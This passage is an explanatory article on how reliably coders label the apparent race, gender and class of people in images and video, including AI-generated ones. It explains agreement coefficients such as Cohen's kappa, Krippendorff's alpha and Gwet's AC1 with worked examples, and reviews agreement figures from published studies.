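# How reliable are labels of apparent race, gender and social class assigned to people in images and video?

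## What does a coder record when labelling a stranger in an image?

In visual content analysis, researchers collect a set of images or videos, write a codebook of rules for describing what appears in them, and have people called coders apply the rules to every item. They can then count the labels and report, for example, what share of the doctors in a year of advertisements look like women. Researchers use the method on photographs, films, social media clips and, increasingly, AI-generated images.

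Many of these studies include the race, gender, age or social class of each person pictured. The coder usually knows nothing about that person beyond the picture, so this apparent label records how the person looked to the coder. Coders usually agree on gender, agree less on race, and sometimes barely agree on class, partly because each of these words can mean several things and many studies don't specify which.

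### One study's codebook

In *Depictions of Depression in Generative AI Video Models*, Flathers, Smith and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 the one-word prompt "Depression" 100 times, half through the consumer app and half through the developer interface. Two of the authors independently coded all 100 videos. For demographics, they filled in one row for each person who appeared, even if only the hands or a silhouette showed, and one for each voice-over with no visible speaker. If a coder could not tell whether the same person appeared before and after a cut, they added a new row for the person after it.

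*Depictions of Depression in Generative AI Video Models* (2026) was published as a preprint with its codebook. Coders recorded "observed gender presentation" as man, woman, nonbinary or unclear. For race, they had no fixed list and wrote down the race or ethnicity they observed, or "unclear". The authors later sorted these entries into six groups (Black, White, Latino/Hispanic, Asian, Arab/Middle Eastern and Indian). Coders recorded apparent socioeconomic status, or apparent class, as low, middle, high or unclear. Only this field came with a list of cues: the quality and upkeep of clothing, grooming, and the setting, from a sparse room to an affluent one. The authors called the class label "inherently a rough inference".

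Without an "unclear" option, a coder who sees only the back of someone's head has to guess, and the guess is recorded like any other observation. But deciding when to use "unclear" is also a judgement. Two coders may both suspect that a figure is middle class, but one writes "middle" while the other writes "unclear".

The study's original plan excluded from the substantive analysis any field on which the two coders agreed too little, and some of the demographic fields failed that test. The published article treats the demographic labels as "perceived and not ground truth".

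### Four things a race label can stand for

The sociologist Wendy Roth (2016), in *The multiple dimensions of race*, argues that researchers use the one word "race" for several variables that correlate but do not coincide. Her list has six entries. For someone working with pictures, four meanings cover most of it: the race a person gives for themselves, the race other people assign to them, physical traits such as skin tone, and ancestry. (She also includes "reflected race", the race a person believes others take them for, which no coder could get from a picture.)

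*Beyond the Boxes, Part 3*, a guide for population health researchers by Smith, Martinez and colleagues, quotes Roth's example of Salvador, a restaurant worker in New York. Salvador gives his race as Puerto Rican. He is dark-skinned with Indigenous features, and some Americans see him as Black. He thinks Americans see him as Hispanic because of his accent and name. On the census he ticks White, because no option fits and in Puerto Rico his mixed ancestry let him count himself as closer to White than to Black. A coder with only his photograph would have neither the accent nor the name and might well write "Black", which, like each of the other answers, would be correct for some question about his race.

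In *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019) apply Roth's scheme to research on bias in algorithms. They list how researchers typically measure each dimension and which outcomes it is suited to studying. The table condenses their list and adds ancestry, which they left out because geneticists and sociologists have criticised the use of "race" to mean genetic descent.

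| Meaning of "race" | How a researcher obtains it | Questions it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Self-identification | The person answers, in their own words or from a list | Voting, attitudes, social networks; population change and disease rates |
| Classification by others | An observer assigns a category, on sight or after some interaction | Discrimination, racial profiling, unequal treatment in services |
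| Physical traits | An observer or instrument scores skin colour, hair or facial features | Discrimination that follows appearance, without fixed racial categories |
| Ancestry | Family records or genetic tests | Descent and genetic variation |

Hanna and colleagues distinguish between observers classifying a person's race from appearance alone and doing so after interaction, when language, accent or surname can also inform the judgement. A coder with a still photograph can judge only from appearance. A clip with speech can also reveal language and accent, so a race label from video with sound is not quite the same measurement as one from a silent frame.

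Some researchers label a trait instead of a racial category. In *A Friendly Face*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi (2023) coded the skin colour of AI-generated portraits from "lighter" to "darker" because they considered it more objective than race. In *Shades of Race*, Feliciano (2016) found that observers classifying the race of online daters from photographs relied mainly on skin colour, linking medium skin to "Latino" and dark skin, most strongly, to "Black". But a finding about darker-skinned people can't be assumed to hold for Black people, because the two groups only partly overlap.

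How often people's self-identification differs from how others classify them depends on the group. Feliciano cites an earlier American study in which observers' labels matched the self-identification of over 97% of Black and White respondents, but only 50% of those who identified as "other". A study can therefore treat the two as interchangeable with little noticeable error if nearly everyone in its images looks plainly Black or White, but not if many are Latino or multiracial. The basis for racial labels can also change within a single data series. Hanna and colleagues recount that in 1960 the US Census moved from having interviewers identify people's race to asking people to identify their own.

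### The same distinctions for gender and class

Gender similarly divides into identity, which a person can report, and presentation, which shows in hair, clothing and bearing. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), which adds demographic labels to a very large collection of web images, states that a picture supports only a label of perceived gender and does not establish a person's self-identified gender or biological sex. Presentation and identity match for most people, which is probably why studies so often treat them as one thing.

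The wording of a codebook can separate a person's appearance from their sex or gender identity, or it can confuse them. For *Let's talk about body neutrality*, an analysis of TikTok videos, coders chose among "masculine", "feminine" and "androgynous", which describe how someone looks. For *Visual representation bias in artificial intelligence–generated depictions*, a study of AI images of clinicians, two anaesthesiologists recorded "apparent sex" from visual presentation and clothing style, so a field named for a bodily category was filled in from presentation and dress. The Sora 2 codebook includes the option "nonbinary", an identity that no particular look establishes. According to *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, coders for an earlier image dataset used that category for fewer than 1% of the people they labelled.

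The gap between a coder's label and a person's own answer is wider for class than for race, where both at least tend to use the same list of categories. Researchers who study socioeconomic status through surveys ask about things that have definite answers. *The relation between family socioeconomic status and depressive symptoms*, a meta-analysis of studies of Chinese children and adolescents, sorts its studies by whether they measured family income, education, occupation or a composite of these. An image shows none of these directly, except when a uniform indicates someone's occupation. A coder sees clothing, grooming and a room. In *Recapitulation of Ageism in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images*, Martens, Virgin and colleagues (2025) had coders sort pictures of older adults into upper, middle and lower class or "unknown", and they describe the judgement as subjective and drawn from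 clothing and context. Apparent class is an impression of the whole scene, and some of that scene may belong to the photographer rather than the person pictured.

### Which question needs which label

A study of how audiences interpret media needs perceived categories. People who see an advertisement do not know how the actor identifies, and what they learn from it about who gets to be a doctor depends on how the actor looks to them. Coders' labels of apparent race, gender and class are therefore the right data for such a study, even if the actors could easily be asked how they identify.

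Feliciano points out that people have to place someone in a racial category before they can discriminate by race, and that police officers, doormen and salespeople often do this, as a coder does, from little more than appearance. She cites research in which the race others assigned to a person mattered more for their health than the race they identified with, which would mean that standard survey questions understate the health gap between Latino and White Americans.

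Perceived race can also differ in informative ways among people who identify alike. *How External Racial Classifications Shape Latino Dating Choices* (2014) draws on more than 6,000 dating profiles. Self-identified Latinos who looked White to observers were the most likely to exclude Black people as possible dates and to include White people. Those who looked Black showed the reverse pattern, and those who looked Latino fell in between. An analysis of self-identification alone would have put all of them in one group. (The result is a correlation, and people who look different may also have grown up in different places and families.)

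To make claims about who the people in an image are, researchers need to know how those people identify themselves. Suppose a researcher codes the staff photographs on a company's website and finds that 8% of the people look Black. That figure describes what a visitor to the website sees, but it doesn't establish the makeup of the company's workforce, since some employees who identify as Black may not look Black to the coder, and some who look Black may identify differently. The same limit applies to counts of women among the scientists in a textbook and to any statement about the income of people in street photographs.

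*Capturing Complexity in the United States* (2012) notes that most data collection treats self-identification and classification by others as interchangeable, as if both were related to a person's life chances in the same way. Hanna and colleagues warn that a measure unsuited to the process under study can misrepresent or understate racial disparities. Smith and colleagues found that the vast majority of the population health studies they reviewed gave too little information to show how the researchers had measured race or ethnicity.

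### Coders can agree and still be wrong

Reliability is the degree to which independent coders, or one coder at two times, give the same label to the same item. Validity is the degree to which a label measures what the researchers say it measures. Researchers usually report reliability as a coefficient, such as kappa, that corrects for agreement expected by chance. Validity has no standard coefficient, and readers can easily mistake a high kappa for evidence of it.

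*REVISE* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports that many people in OpenImages, a widely used photograph collection, are too small in the frame for anyone to determine their gender. Coders had nevertheless labelled them male 69% of the time, especially in scenes of parks and outdoor sports fields. Two coders who both write "male" for every distant figure on a football pitch would agree perfectly, but they would be inferring gender from the setting, not from anything they could see of the person. Wang and colleagues did not measure agreement on these figures, and many of them may well have been men.

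Training can also make coders agree by giving them a shared convention, sometimes deliberately. Before coding, the ten coders in the study by Martens and colleagues met to settle their criteria. They decided that "Asian" would cover East Asian, South Asian and Indian figures, and that mixed or ambiguous figures would be labelled "unknown". This is sensible and makes the labels more consistent, but the labels then partly reflect the rules agreed at that meeting, and viewers who weren't there may sort the same faces differently.

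What the pictured people say about themselves, which a few image collections now gather, is the right check on labels meant to record identity, but not on labels meant to record how strangers see them. Among Feliciano's daters who identified as Black along with another race, observers overwhelmingly placed those with dark skin in the Black category alone. In a study of how strangers see people, a coder who writes "Black" for such a photograph has labelled it correctly, yet checking that label against the dater's profile would count it as an error. Similarly, almost every stranger who meets Salvador would be wrong if judged against his census answer.

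A better check on a perceived label is how the viewers the study is about perceive the person. Agreement between coders therefore matters more for perceived labels than for something like income, where any number of coders could share a mistaken impression. But coders differ from ordinary viewers. Those in the Sora 2 study went through each video three times, pausing and stepping through frames where necessary, which hardly anyone scrolling through a feed would do. In *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets*, Garcia, Hirota and colleagues (2023) cropped each person out of the photograph before asking coders for age, gender, skin tone and ethnicity, so that the surroundings would not influence the answer, though ordinary viewers do see the surroundings. Fraser and colleagues wanted labels that an average viewer would give, but the three coders were the authors themselves, all highly educated women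 in their thirties and forties with lighter to medium skin.

There is also no single population of viewers whose judgments a coder should match. Osanami Törngren, Nyström and Moriuchi (2026), in *What is socially constructed about race?*, showed 88 students in Japan, Sweden and the United States the same 24 portraits. The faces should have been easy to label, because they were chosen so that self-reported race matched the race that earlier viewers saw in them. The students still assigned race differently from country to country. A study of "perceived race" therefore needs to specify whose perception it measures.

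### Figures with no one to ask

AI-generated people cannot self-identify. Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023), in *Stable Bias*, observe that artificial depictions of fictive humans have no inherent gender or ethnicity and do not belong to socially constructed groups. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026) concludes that only aspects such as perceived gender exist for these figures to be measured. A label cannot misgender them, because no real person has authority over the identity, although the paper adds that labelling still reinforces gender norms. Similarly, a figure in a generated video has no actual income, so a coder can record only its apparent class.

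Luccioni and colleagues built a reference set of image clusters for different genders, then assigned other generated images to the cluster they most resembled numerically, rather than classifying the figures directly. This avoids some of the problems of direct labels, but someone still has to interpret the clusters.

Another approach treats the race and gender requested in an image generator's prompt as the true label for each face in the image. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) tested three automated classifiers this way, using two image generators and prompts for groups whose members all shared one race and gender, such as "a group of three Black women". The researchers kept only the images with the right number of faces, 1,832 faces in all. Two of the three classifiers matched the requested race 95–96% of the time.

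If a generator draws a face that most viewers would take for a different race or gender than the prompt requested, however, the viewers are the better guide to what the image depicts. High scores for matching labels to the request may also come partly from generators drawing an explicitly requested group in its most recognisable form, which would make these faces easier to label than those generated when nobody specifies race. Audits of bias usually depend on prompts that leave race unspecified. The single-word prompt "Depression", for example, requests no race or gender to check against, so coders can compare their labels only with one another's.

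## How is agreement between coders measured?

Researchers have at least two coders label the same images without conferring, then calculate how often the labels match. They usually do this for only part of a collection, typically 10–30% according to Conry-Murray, Waltzer and colleagues (2024) in *Validity and Transparency in Quantifying Open-Ended Data*.

### From percent agreement to kappa

Percent agreement is the share of items to which the coders gave the same label. *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, a chapter from a handbook by the statistician Kilem Gwet, has an invented example with 100 items and two categories. Suppose the items are pictures of people and the categories are "looks like a man" and "looks like a woman". Coders A and B agree on "man" for 35 pictures and on "woman" for 40. For 20 pictures A writes "man" and B writes "woman", and for the other 5 the reverse.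 They agree on 75 of the 100 pictures, so their observed agreement, po, is 0.75.

Some of those matches would have turned up even if neither coder had looked at the pictures. A wrote "man" 55 times and B wrote it 40 times. If each had scattered those labels at random, both would have written "man" for about 0.55 × 0.40 = 22% of the pictures and "woman" for about 0.45 × 0.60 = 27%. The agreement expected by chance, pe, is therefore 0.49. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed kappa to take this into account:

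kappa = (po − pe) / (1 − pe) = (0.75 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.51

The denominator is the most agreement beyond chance that coders could achieve, and the numerator is what they did achieve, so A and B got about half way from chance to perfect agreement. Kappa is negative when coders agree less often than chance predicts. *ragR* (2026), a paper on software for evaluating question-answering systems, gives two edge cases: kappa is 0 when one coder uses only one of two categories and the other uses both, and undefined when both coders put every item in the same category.

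Cohen calculated chance agreement from each coder's own label frequencies. Five years earlier, William Scott had pooled the two coders' labels. In Gwet's example, 47.5% of all the labels are "man", so Scott's chance agreement is 0.475² + 0.525² = 0.501, and his coefficient, pi, is 0.499. Pooling never gives a lower chance agreement than Cohen's method, so kappa is slightly higher than pi when the two coders use the labels at different rates.

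### More coders, missing labels and ordered categories

With three or more coders, "percent agreement" can mean either the share of images on which all coders agree or the average share on which any two coders agree. Suppose three coders all agree on 80 of 100 images and split two to one on the other 20. Unanimous agreement is 80%, but one of the three pairs of coders still agrees on each split image, so pairwise agreement is 0.80 + 0.20/3 = 87%. Fleiss's kappa, which Joseph Fleiss introduced in 1971, uses the pairwise figure as po. To get pe, researchers square each category's share of all the labels and add up the squares. If half of the labels are "man" and half are "woman", pe is 0.50 and Fleiss's kappa is 0.73. Despite its name, Fleiss's kappa extends Scott's pi rather than Cohen's kappa, according to the history in *Toward improved inference for Krippendorff's Alpha agreement coefficient*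 (2022).

The communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff based his measure, alpha, on disagreement instead. Alpha is 1 − Do/De, where Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected by chance. In an example from *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011), two observers each label the same ten items 0 or 1. They disagree on four, so Do is 0.40. Of their 20 labels, 14 are 0 and 6 are 1, so two labels drawn at random will differ with probability 2 × 14 × 6 / (20 × 19) = 0.442, which is De. Alpha is then 0.095, so the observers do little better than chance even though they agree on 60% of the items.

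For two coders with no missing labels, alpha and Scott's pi are almost identical. Researchers choose alpha mainly because it also works with more than two coders, missing labels, and ordered or numerical scales. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) proposed alpha as the standard measure for content analysis, and Marzi, Balzano and Marchiori (2024) provide an online calculator.

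An item that only one coder labelled is left out of alpha because there is no pair of labels to compare. How researchers treat "unclear" can therefore change the result. Suppose one coder writes "middle class" and the other writes "unclear". If the researchers treat "unclear" as a category, this is a disagreement. If they treat it as a missing label, the image is left out and alpha will probably be higher.

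Apparent class also has an order, so a disagreement between "low" and "high" is worse than one between "low" and "middle". Suppose two coders label 100 figures and agree on 20 as low, 40 as middle and 10 as high. They split between low and middle on 16 and between middle and high on 14, and within each of these two sets each coder chooses the higher class half the time. Ordinary kappa is 0.49. Weighted kappa, which Cohen added in 1968, gives partial credit for near misses. *PrivDev* (2026) uses quadratic weights for a privacy-labelling task. With these weights, the distance between the two labels is divided by the largest possible distance and squared, and the credit is 1 minus the result. The credit is 0.75 for low against middle and 0 for low against high, and kappa rises to 0.66. With linear weights, which *ragR* uses, the credit for low against middle is 0.5 and kappa is 0.56.

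Krippendorff's example with four observers shows the same effect. Alpha is 0.743 if the values are treated as unordered names, 0.815 if they are treated as ranks and 0.849 if they are treated as evenly spaced numbers. Any of these treatments can be legitimate, but readers need to know which one a study used. The label "unclear" has no place on a scale from low to high, so researchers must decide separately how to treat it.

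### When 90% agreement gives two different kappas

Chance agreement depends on prevalence, the share of items in each category. Suppose two coders label 100 figures in each of two sets of advertisements as Black or White, and agree on 90 in each set.

| | Balanced set | Lopsided set |
|---|---|---|
| Both coders write "White" | 45 | 85 |
| Both coders write "Black" | 45 | 5 |
| A writes "White", B writes "Black" | 5 | 5 |
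| A writes "Black", B writes "White" | 5 | 5 |
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement (Cohen) | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.88 |

In the balanced set, each coder writes "White" half the time, so chance agreement is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 and kappa is 0.40/0.50 = 0.80. In the lopsided set, each coder writes "White" 90% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The coders' agreement exceeds chance by 0.08 out of a possible 0.18, so kappa is 0.08/0.18 = 0.44.

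The gap between percent agreement and kappa can be much larger. *Translation, contextual adaptation, and preliminary evaluation of INCRESE-Norwegian Young* covers a checklist for describing people's recorded recovery stories. One item, on whether the narrator has difficulty seeing, had a test–retest kappa of 0.00 despite 98.8% agreement. *Comparing Agreement Indices to Assess Inter-Observer Reliability*, a study of animal welfare indicators, also found very low kappa-type values despite high agreement among three observers, so adding a coder doesn't remove the problem.

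### Is the low kappa a mistake?

Gwet's *The Paradoxes of Agreement Coefficients* (2013) credits Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti with exposing this "kappa paradox" in 1990. They considered the low value a defect, since coders can agree strongly and still score poorly just because one category is common. Gwet agrees and extends the criticism to Scott's pi and Krippendorff's alpha.

Gwet objects to the chance term. Multiplying the coders' label frequencies gives a probability of agreement only if their labels are independent. But coders who recognise what they see in the same picture don't label it independently, and Gwet thinks only some of their agreements can be luck. In the lopsided set, the coders would reach the chance agreement of 0.82 if they guessed on every picture.

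His alternative, AC1, keeps the form of kappa but replaces pe. Gwet supposes that coders are certain about some items and flip a fair coin for the rest. When at least one of them flips a coin, they agree half of the time. Nobody can observe how often that happens, so he estimates it from how evenly the labels are spread, as 4π(1 − π), where π is the pooled share of one category. Half of this gives a chance agreement of 2π(1 − π). For the lopsided set that is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, and AC1 is (0.90 − 0.18)/(1 − 0.18) = 0.88. (AC2 is the weighted version for ordered categories.)

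Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, reply that AC1's term for chance agreement, 2π(1 − π), is the rate at which two independent coders with the same label frequencies would disagree. This is why AC1 rises and kappa falls as a set becomes more unbalanced. In one of their examples, two coders each put 10 of 100 items in the rare category but never pick the same item. They agree on 80% of items, the lowest figure possible with those frequencies. Kappa is −0.11, but AC1 is 0.76. Vach and Gerke call the campaign to replace kappa with AC1 an attempt at "whitewashing the deficits of binary assessment rules".

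Krippendorff's definition of alpha supports the same reading. For him, alpha is zero when coders cannot distinguish among the items, or label them as if drawing at random from the overall distribution. In the lopsided set, the coders agreed on only 5 of the 15 figures that either of them labeled "Black". The 85 shared "White" labels show that both coders found White figures common, but they are weak evidence that the coders can tell the two groups apart. On this view, a low alpha correctly indicates that the data do not demonstrate this ability. The coders may still have it, and a set with more Black figures might show that they do.

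This second reading seems more useful for most studies of representation, because researchers often want to count the rare category. A study of how often advertisements show Black doctors depends on those 15 figures, whether or not the coders agreed on them. For a study that claims only that nearly everyone pictured looks White, the 90% agreement is reassuring enough.

### Testing the coefficients against a known answer

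Simulations and experiments have not ended the dispute, largely because researchers disagree about what the right answer would be.

In *Multi-Label Agreement*, Menzner and Leidner (2026) simulated coders who ignored the items and assigned each label at random 20% of the time. A kappa-type coefficient with pooled frequencies averaged about zero, as one would want for random labels, but AC1 averaged 0.53. They then simulated coders who knew the correct labels but got each one wrong 10% of the time. At the same 20% prevalence, the kappa-type coefficient was 0.52 and AC1 was 0.71. An AC1 of 0.53 and a kappa of 0.52 could therefore easily be mistaken for similar results, although the first came from coders who guessed every label and the second from coders who got each label right 90% of the time. Menzner and Leidner don't recommend one coefficient over the other, but argue that zero means something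 different for each and that researchers should choose one before seeing the results.

Conry-Murray and colleagues simulated pairs of fairly good coders 5,000 times. When the two categories were equally common, agreement averaged 0.82 and kappa 0.67. When one category made up 90% of the items, agreement stayed at about 0.82 but kappa fell to 0.42. They suggest reporting percent agreement alongside kappa when there are only two categories, especially when one is rare.

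The most direct challenge to kappa is an experiment with real coders, reported in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2022). More than 300 people judged online which of several bars was longest. The researchers had set the lengths, so they knew which judgements were right. They estimated chance agreement as twice the rate at which pairs agreed on a wrong bar, and subtracted it from observed agreement to get a "true" reliability. They grouped the judgements into 384 sessions of 100 paired labels, varying the difficulty, the number of categories and the prevalence.

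Percent agreement, which textbooks warn against, predicted true reliability best, accounting for 84% of the variation between sessions. AC1 accounted for 72%, and kappa, pi and alpha for only 31%. True reliability averaged 0.56, compared with estimates of 0.69 from percent agreement, 0.60 from AC1 and 0.24 from kappa. In sessions where 99% of the items fell into one category, kappa averaged 0.04, although true reliability was the same as in balanced sessions.

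Zhao and colleagues conclude that kappa-type coefficients greatly overstate how much coders guess, and for bars they make a good case. But their "true" reliability measures how well people judge bars regardless of the mix, not how trustworthy the labels are in a particular set. Suppose a coder mislabels 5% of figures in a set where 99% belong to one category. The coder will produce about five false labels of the rare category for every correct one. A kappa near zero fairly describes those rare labels, even though the coder is no less skilled than on a balanced set. Also, unlike the length of a bar, apparent race and class have no external correct answer.

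In the experiment, AC1 also rose with the number of categories, from an average of 0.47 with two to 0.66 with eight, while true reliability barely changed (0.54 to 0.58). AC1 could therefore overstate reliability for an apparent race field with six or eight categories, even if coders rarely use most of them.

In *Toward Scalable Assessment of Undergraduate Reflective Practice*, Webb, McColley and colleagues (2026) computed percent agreement, kappa, alpha and AC1 for a codebook on student writing, and warned that any one of them alone can misrepresent how well a codebook works. Reporting several is sensible if researchers also publish the counts in each cell of the agreement table and do not pick whichever coefficient is highest.

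### Where the cut-offs come from

Researchers commonly translate kappa into words with a scale that Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977. Agreement counts as slight up to 0.20 and rises one grade with each further 0.20, through fair, moderate and substantial, to almost perfect above 0.80. Landis and Koch acknowledged the divisions were arbitrary but recommended them as a useful guide, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*.

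Krippendorff's thresholds are stricter. In his textbook on content analysis, he advises relying on variables with an alpha of at least 0.800 and using those between 0.667 and 0.800 only for tentative conclusions. These cutoffs are not derived from a calculation. Since alpha is 1 − Do/De, 0.800 means that coders disagree one fifth as often as they would by chance, and 0.667 means one third as often.

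Beckler, Thumser and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability in evaluator-based tests*, call such thresholds arbitrary "rules of thumb". For one video-timing task, they tried to replace the thresholds with estimates of how much error goes with a given level of agreement, by simulating 4,900 evaluators with different amounts of error. Conry-Murray and colleagues advise researchers to choose a cut-off before the test and to set it higher where faulty coding could cause serious harm.

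The cut-offs are also specific to a coefficient. Landis and Koch proposed theirs for kappa, and Vach and Gerke object to applying them to AC1, which is nearly always higher. For the same labels, agreement on the lopsided set would be rated "moderate" using kappa and "almost perfect" using AC1.

Thresholds also give researchers a reason to keep testing until they pass. In a simulation by Conry-Murray and colleagues, six mediocre coders had a Fleiss's kappa of 0.64 as a group. But 52% of the time at least one pair among them reached 0.70, so a team that reported only its best pair could pass that threshold by luck.

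### How precise is a kappa from 100 images?

Kappa varies somewhat from one sample of images to another. A common approximation to its standard error is the square root of po(1 − po)/n, divided by (1 − pe), where n is the number of images that both coders labelled. With 90% agreement on 100 images, the square root is 0.03, so the standard error is 0.03/0.50 = 0.06 for the balanced set and 0.03/0.18 = 0.17 for the lopsided one.

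A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. For the balanced set it runs from 0.68 to 0.92, so the true kappa could be well below Krippendorff's stricter threshold even though the estimate is exactly 0.80. For the lopsided set it runs from 0.12 to 0.77, or from "slight" to "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale. Narrowing the interval to 0.10 on either side would take about 140 images like those in the balanced set, or about 1,070 like those in the lopsided one.

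This approximation treats chance agreement as known, though researchers estimate it from the same labels. Menzner and Leidner recommend a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the coded items and recalculates the coefficient each time, or an equivalent analytic method. The resampling has to follow the study's design. If a video contributes several people, as some did in the Sora 2 study, they should be resampled together, because the same lighting, setting and coder's mood can affect all their labels.

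### One coefficient can hide a bad category or a bad variable

Even a precise kappa for a variable is an average over its categories. Researchers can check each category by calculating how often one coder used it when the other did. In the lopsided set, each coder labeled 10 figures "Black" and 5 figures got that label from both, so agreement on that category is 50%. For "White" it is 85 out of 90, or 94%.

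With three or more categories, researchers can also calculate a separate kappa for each category against all the others, which *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* recommends doing routinely. Suppose two coders agree on 62 White, 20 Black and 6 Latino figures out of 100. On the other 12, one coder chooses White and the other Latino, with 6 in each direction. Kappa for the whole variable is a respectable 0.75, but it is 1.00 for "Black" and only 0.43 for "Latino". Any finding about Latino figures depends on the 0.43.

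Averaging across variables can also hide poor agreement on one of them. A codebook with nine variables at a kappa of 0.90 and one, perhaps apparent class, at 0.10 has a mean of 0.82. A paper that reports only this mean appears to pass every usual test. Krippendorff's alpha is calculated for one variable at a time, and Artstein (2017), in *Inter-annotator agreement*, warns more generally that overall coefficients can mask differences between items, labels and coders.

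Menzner and Leidner had three coders mark types of bias in four sentences from news articles. The coefficient across all labels was 0.232, but for individual labels it ranged from −0.125 for "political bias" to 1.000 for "faulty analogy". The overall figure is a weighted average of the figures for individual labels. Kappa-type coefficients give rare labels less weight, so poor agreement on a rare label barely affects the overall figure. AC1 gives rare labels more weight, and it was 0.903 across the 31 available types. When Menzner and Leidner removed the 20 types that no coder had used, AC1 fell to 0.646, while the kappa-type figure did not change.

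A category that is very easy to apply can also inflate kappa. When Conry-Murray and colleagues made a quarter of the items easy matches, such as missing data, kappa rose from 0.37 to 0.55 for mediocre coders and from 0 to 0.30 for coders who labelled everything else at random. The same could happen in a study of apparent race that includes unseen people, such as the narrators in the Sora 2 videos, if both coders routinely label them "unclear". Researchers can avoid this by calculating agreement separately for visible people.

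## How closely do coders agree in published studies?

Researchers who publish a separate agreement coefficient for each trait nearly always report one close to 1 for gender. Their coefficients for race range from about 0.4 to above 0.9. Coefficients for age vary almost as widely, and coders often agree less on age than on race.

### Photographs collected from the web

Garcia and colleagues built the PHASE dataset from a sample of images in Google Conceptual Captions, a collection of about 3.3 million web images used to train AI systems. Software found the people in the sample, and the researchers discarded crops that showed no person, several people or something other than a photograph. For each of the 35,347 people left, three workers on the crowd-work site Amazon Mechanical Turk chose labels from lists that always included "unsure".

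All three coders chose the same gender for 92.5% of people (Fleiss's kappa 0.89). They were unanimous only about half the time on age, which had five brackets (kappa 0.44), and on ethnicity, which had eight categories (kappa 0.41). For skin tone, kappa was 0.24 on a six-level scale and 0.59 after the researchers merged the levels into lighter and darker.

Age and ethnicity have similar kappas, but the coders disagreed about them in different ways. At least two of the three coders agreed on age for 97.2% of people, probably because disagreements were mostly between neighbouring brackets, such as "young adult" and "adult" for a face that looks about 30. On ethnicity, about one person in ten got three different labels. Garcia and colleagues gave each person the majority label, so for 39% of people, one of the three coders chose a different ethnicity from the one recorded.

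### AI-generated hospital leaders, patients and doctors

Audits of image generators mostly use portraits of one person, which are easier to label. In *Gender Disparities in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images of Hospital Leadership* (2025), Gisselbaek, Berger-Estilita and colleagues asked three generators for a photo of the face of a hospital's chief executive, medical, nursing or financial officer. They collected 100 images of each role from each generator, 1,200 in all, and two coders independently labelled every image.

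The coders disagreed about gender in one image (kappa 0.998). They disagreed about race in 176 images, or 14.7% (kappa 0.670), and about age in 226, or 18.8% (kappa 0.605), although for age they only had to judge whether the person looked older than 40. They disagreed about race in 22.8% of the images from Midjourney, compared with about 11% of those from the other two generators combined.

The coders had seven options for race, including "multiracial" and "undetermined". Gisselbaek and colleagues merged these into White and non-White before comparing the generators, because few images fell into any one non-White group. The kappa of 0.670 is for the original seven options. Kappa for the merged variable would be about 0.62 if every disagreement had been between White and another option, and 1 if none had been.

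*Demographic inaccuracies and biases in the depiction of patients* (Wiegand, Jung and colleagues, 2025) reports much higher agreement on race from similar pictures. The team generated 9,060 images with the prompt "Photo of the face of a patient with", followed by one of 29 diseases. Twelve medical researchers of nine nationalities coded the images, with two coders per image. Kappa was 0.963 for sex, 0.896 for race, 0.842 for weight and 0.792 for age in three brackets. The race variable had six categories, but only isolated images were coded as Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, or as American Indian or Alaska Native, so in practice the coders were sorting faces into four categories.

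The highest agreement coefficient for race in generated images, 0.92, comes from *SynPain* (Taati, Muzammil and colleagues, 2025). They generated 10,710 images of 5,355 synthetic people to test and train software that detects pain. The audits left race out of the prompt, but Taati and colleagues asked for particular groups, mostly by naming a nationality such as Nigerian or Dutch, and removed the images that did not match. Two coders then agreed perfectly on gender and age.

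One coder's race labels matched the race requested in the prompt for 93.0% of faces, and the other's for 90.5%. The coders agreed with each other more often, on about 94% of faces, based on a kappa of 0.92 and five groups of about equal size. For at least 3% of faces, therefore, both coders chose the same race, but not the one requested. The generator may have drawn someone who looked like a member of another group, or both coders may have misread the face in the same way.

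*Demographic Disparities in AI-Generated Versus Search-Engine-Sourced Images of Ophthalmologists* (Gandhi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,000 AI-generated images with 1,000 from search engines. Two coders applied the same rules to both sets. Kappa for race, in four categories, was 0.88 in each set. Kappa for gender was 1.0 for the generated images and 0.99 for those from search engines.

When coders judged whether doctors looked 50 or older, kappa was 0.66 for the generated images and 0.81 for those from search engines. About half of that gap is due to prevalence, as only 18% of the generated doctors looked 50 or older, against 28% of those from search engines. The coders agreed on age in 89.8% of the generated images and 92.2% of the others. With the generated set's mix of ages, 92.2% agreement would have given a kappa of about 0.74.

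Choi, Chung and Sun (2026), in *Unmasking bias in artificial intelligence*, generated 1,800 images of critical care physicians, 300 for each combination of three generators and two specialties (adult and paediatric). They calculated one kappa per combination, without separating sex from race. Five of the six kappas were between 0.71 and 0.87, but the kappa for Midjourney's images of physicians in adult critical care was 0.44.

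Choi and colleagues also state that the coders disagreed on fewer than 3% of images, which is hard to reconcile with a kappa of 0.44. In that image set, about 9% of the physicians looked female and 43% looked non-White. With those proportions, a kappa of 0.44 implies disagreement on nearly 10% of images if it measures agreement on sex, and on about 27% if it measures agreement on White versus non-White.

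### Film and news

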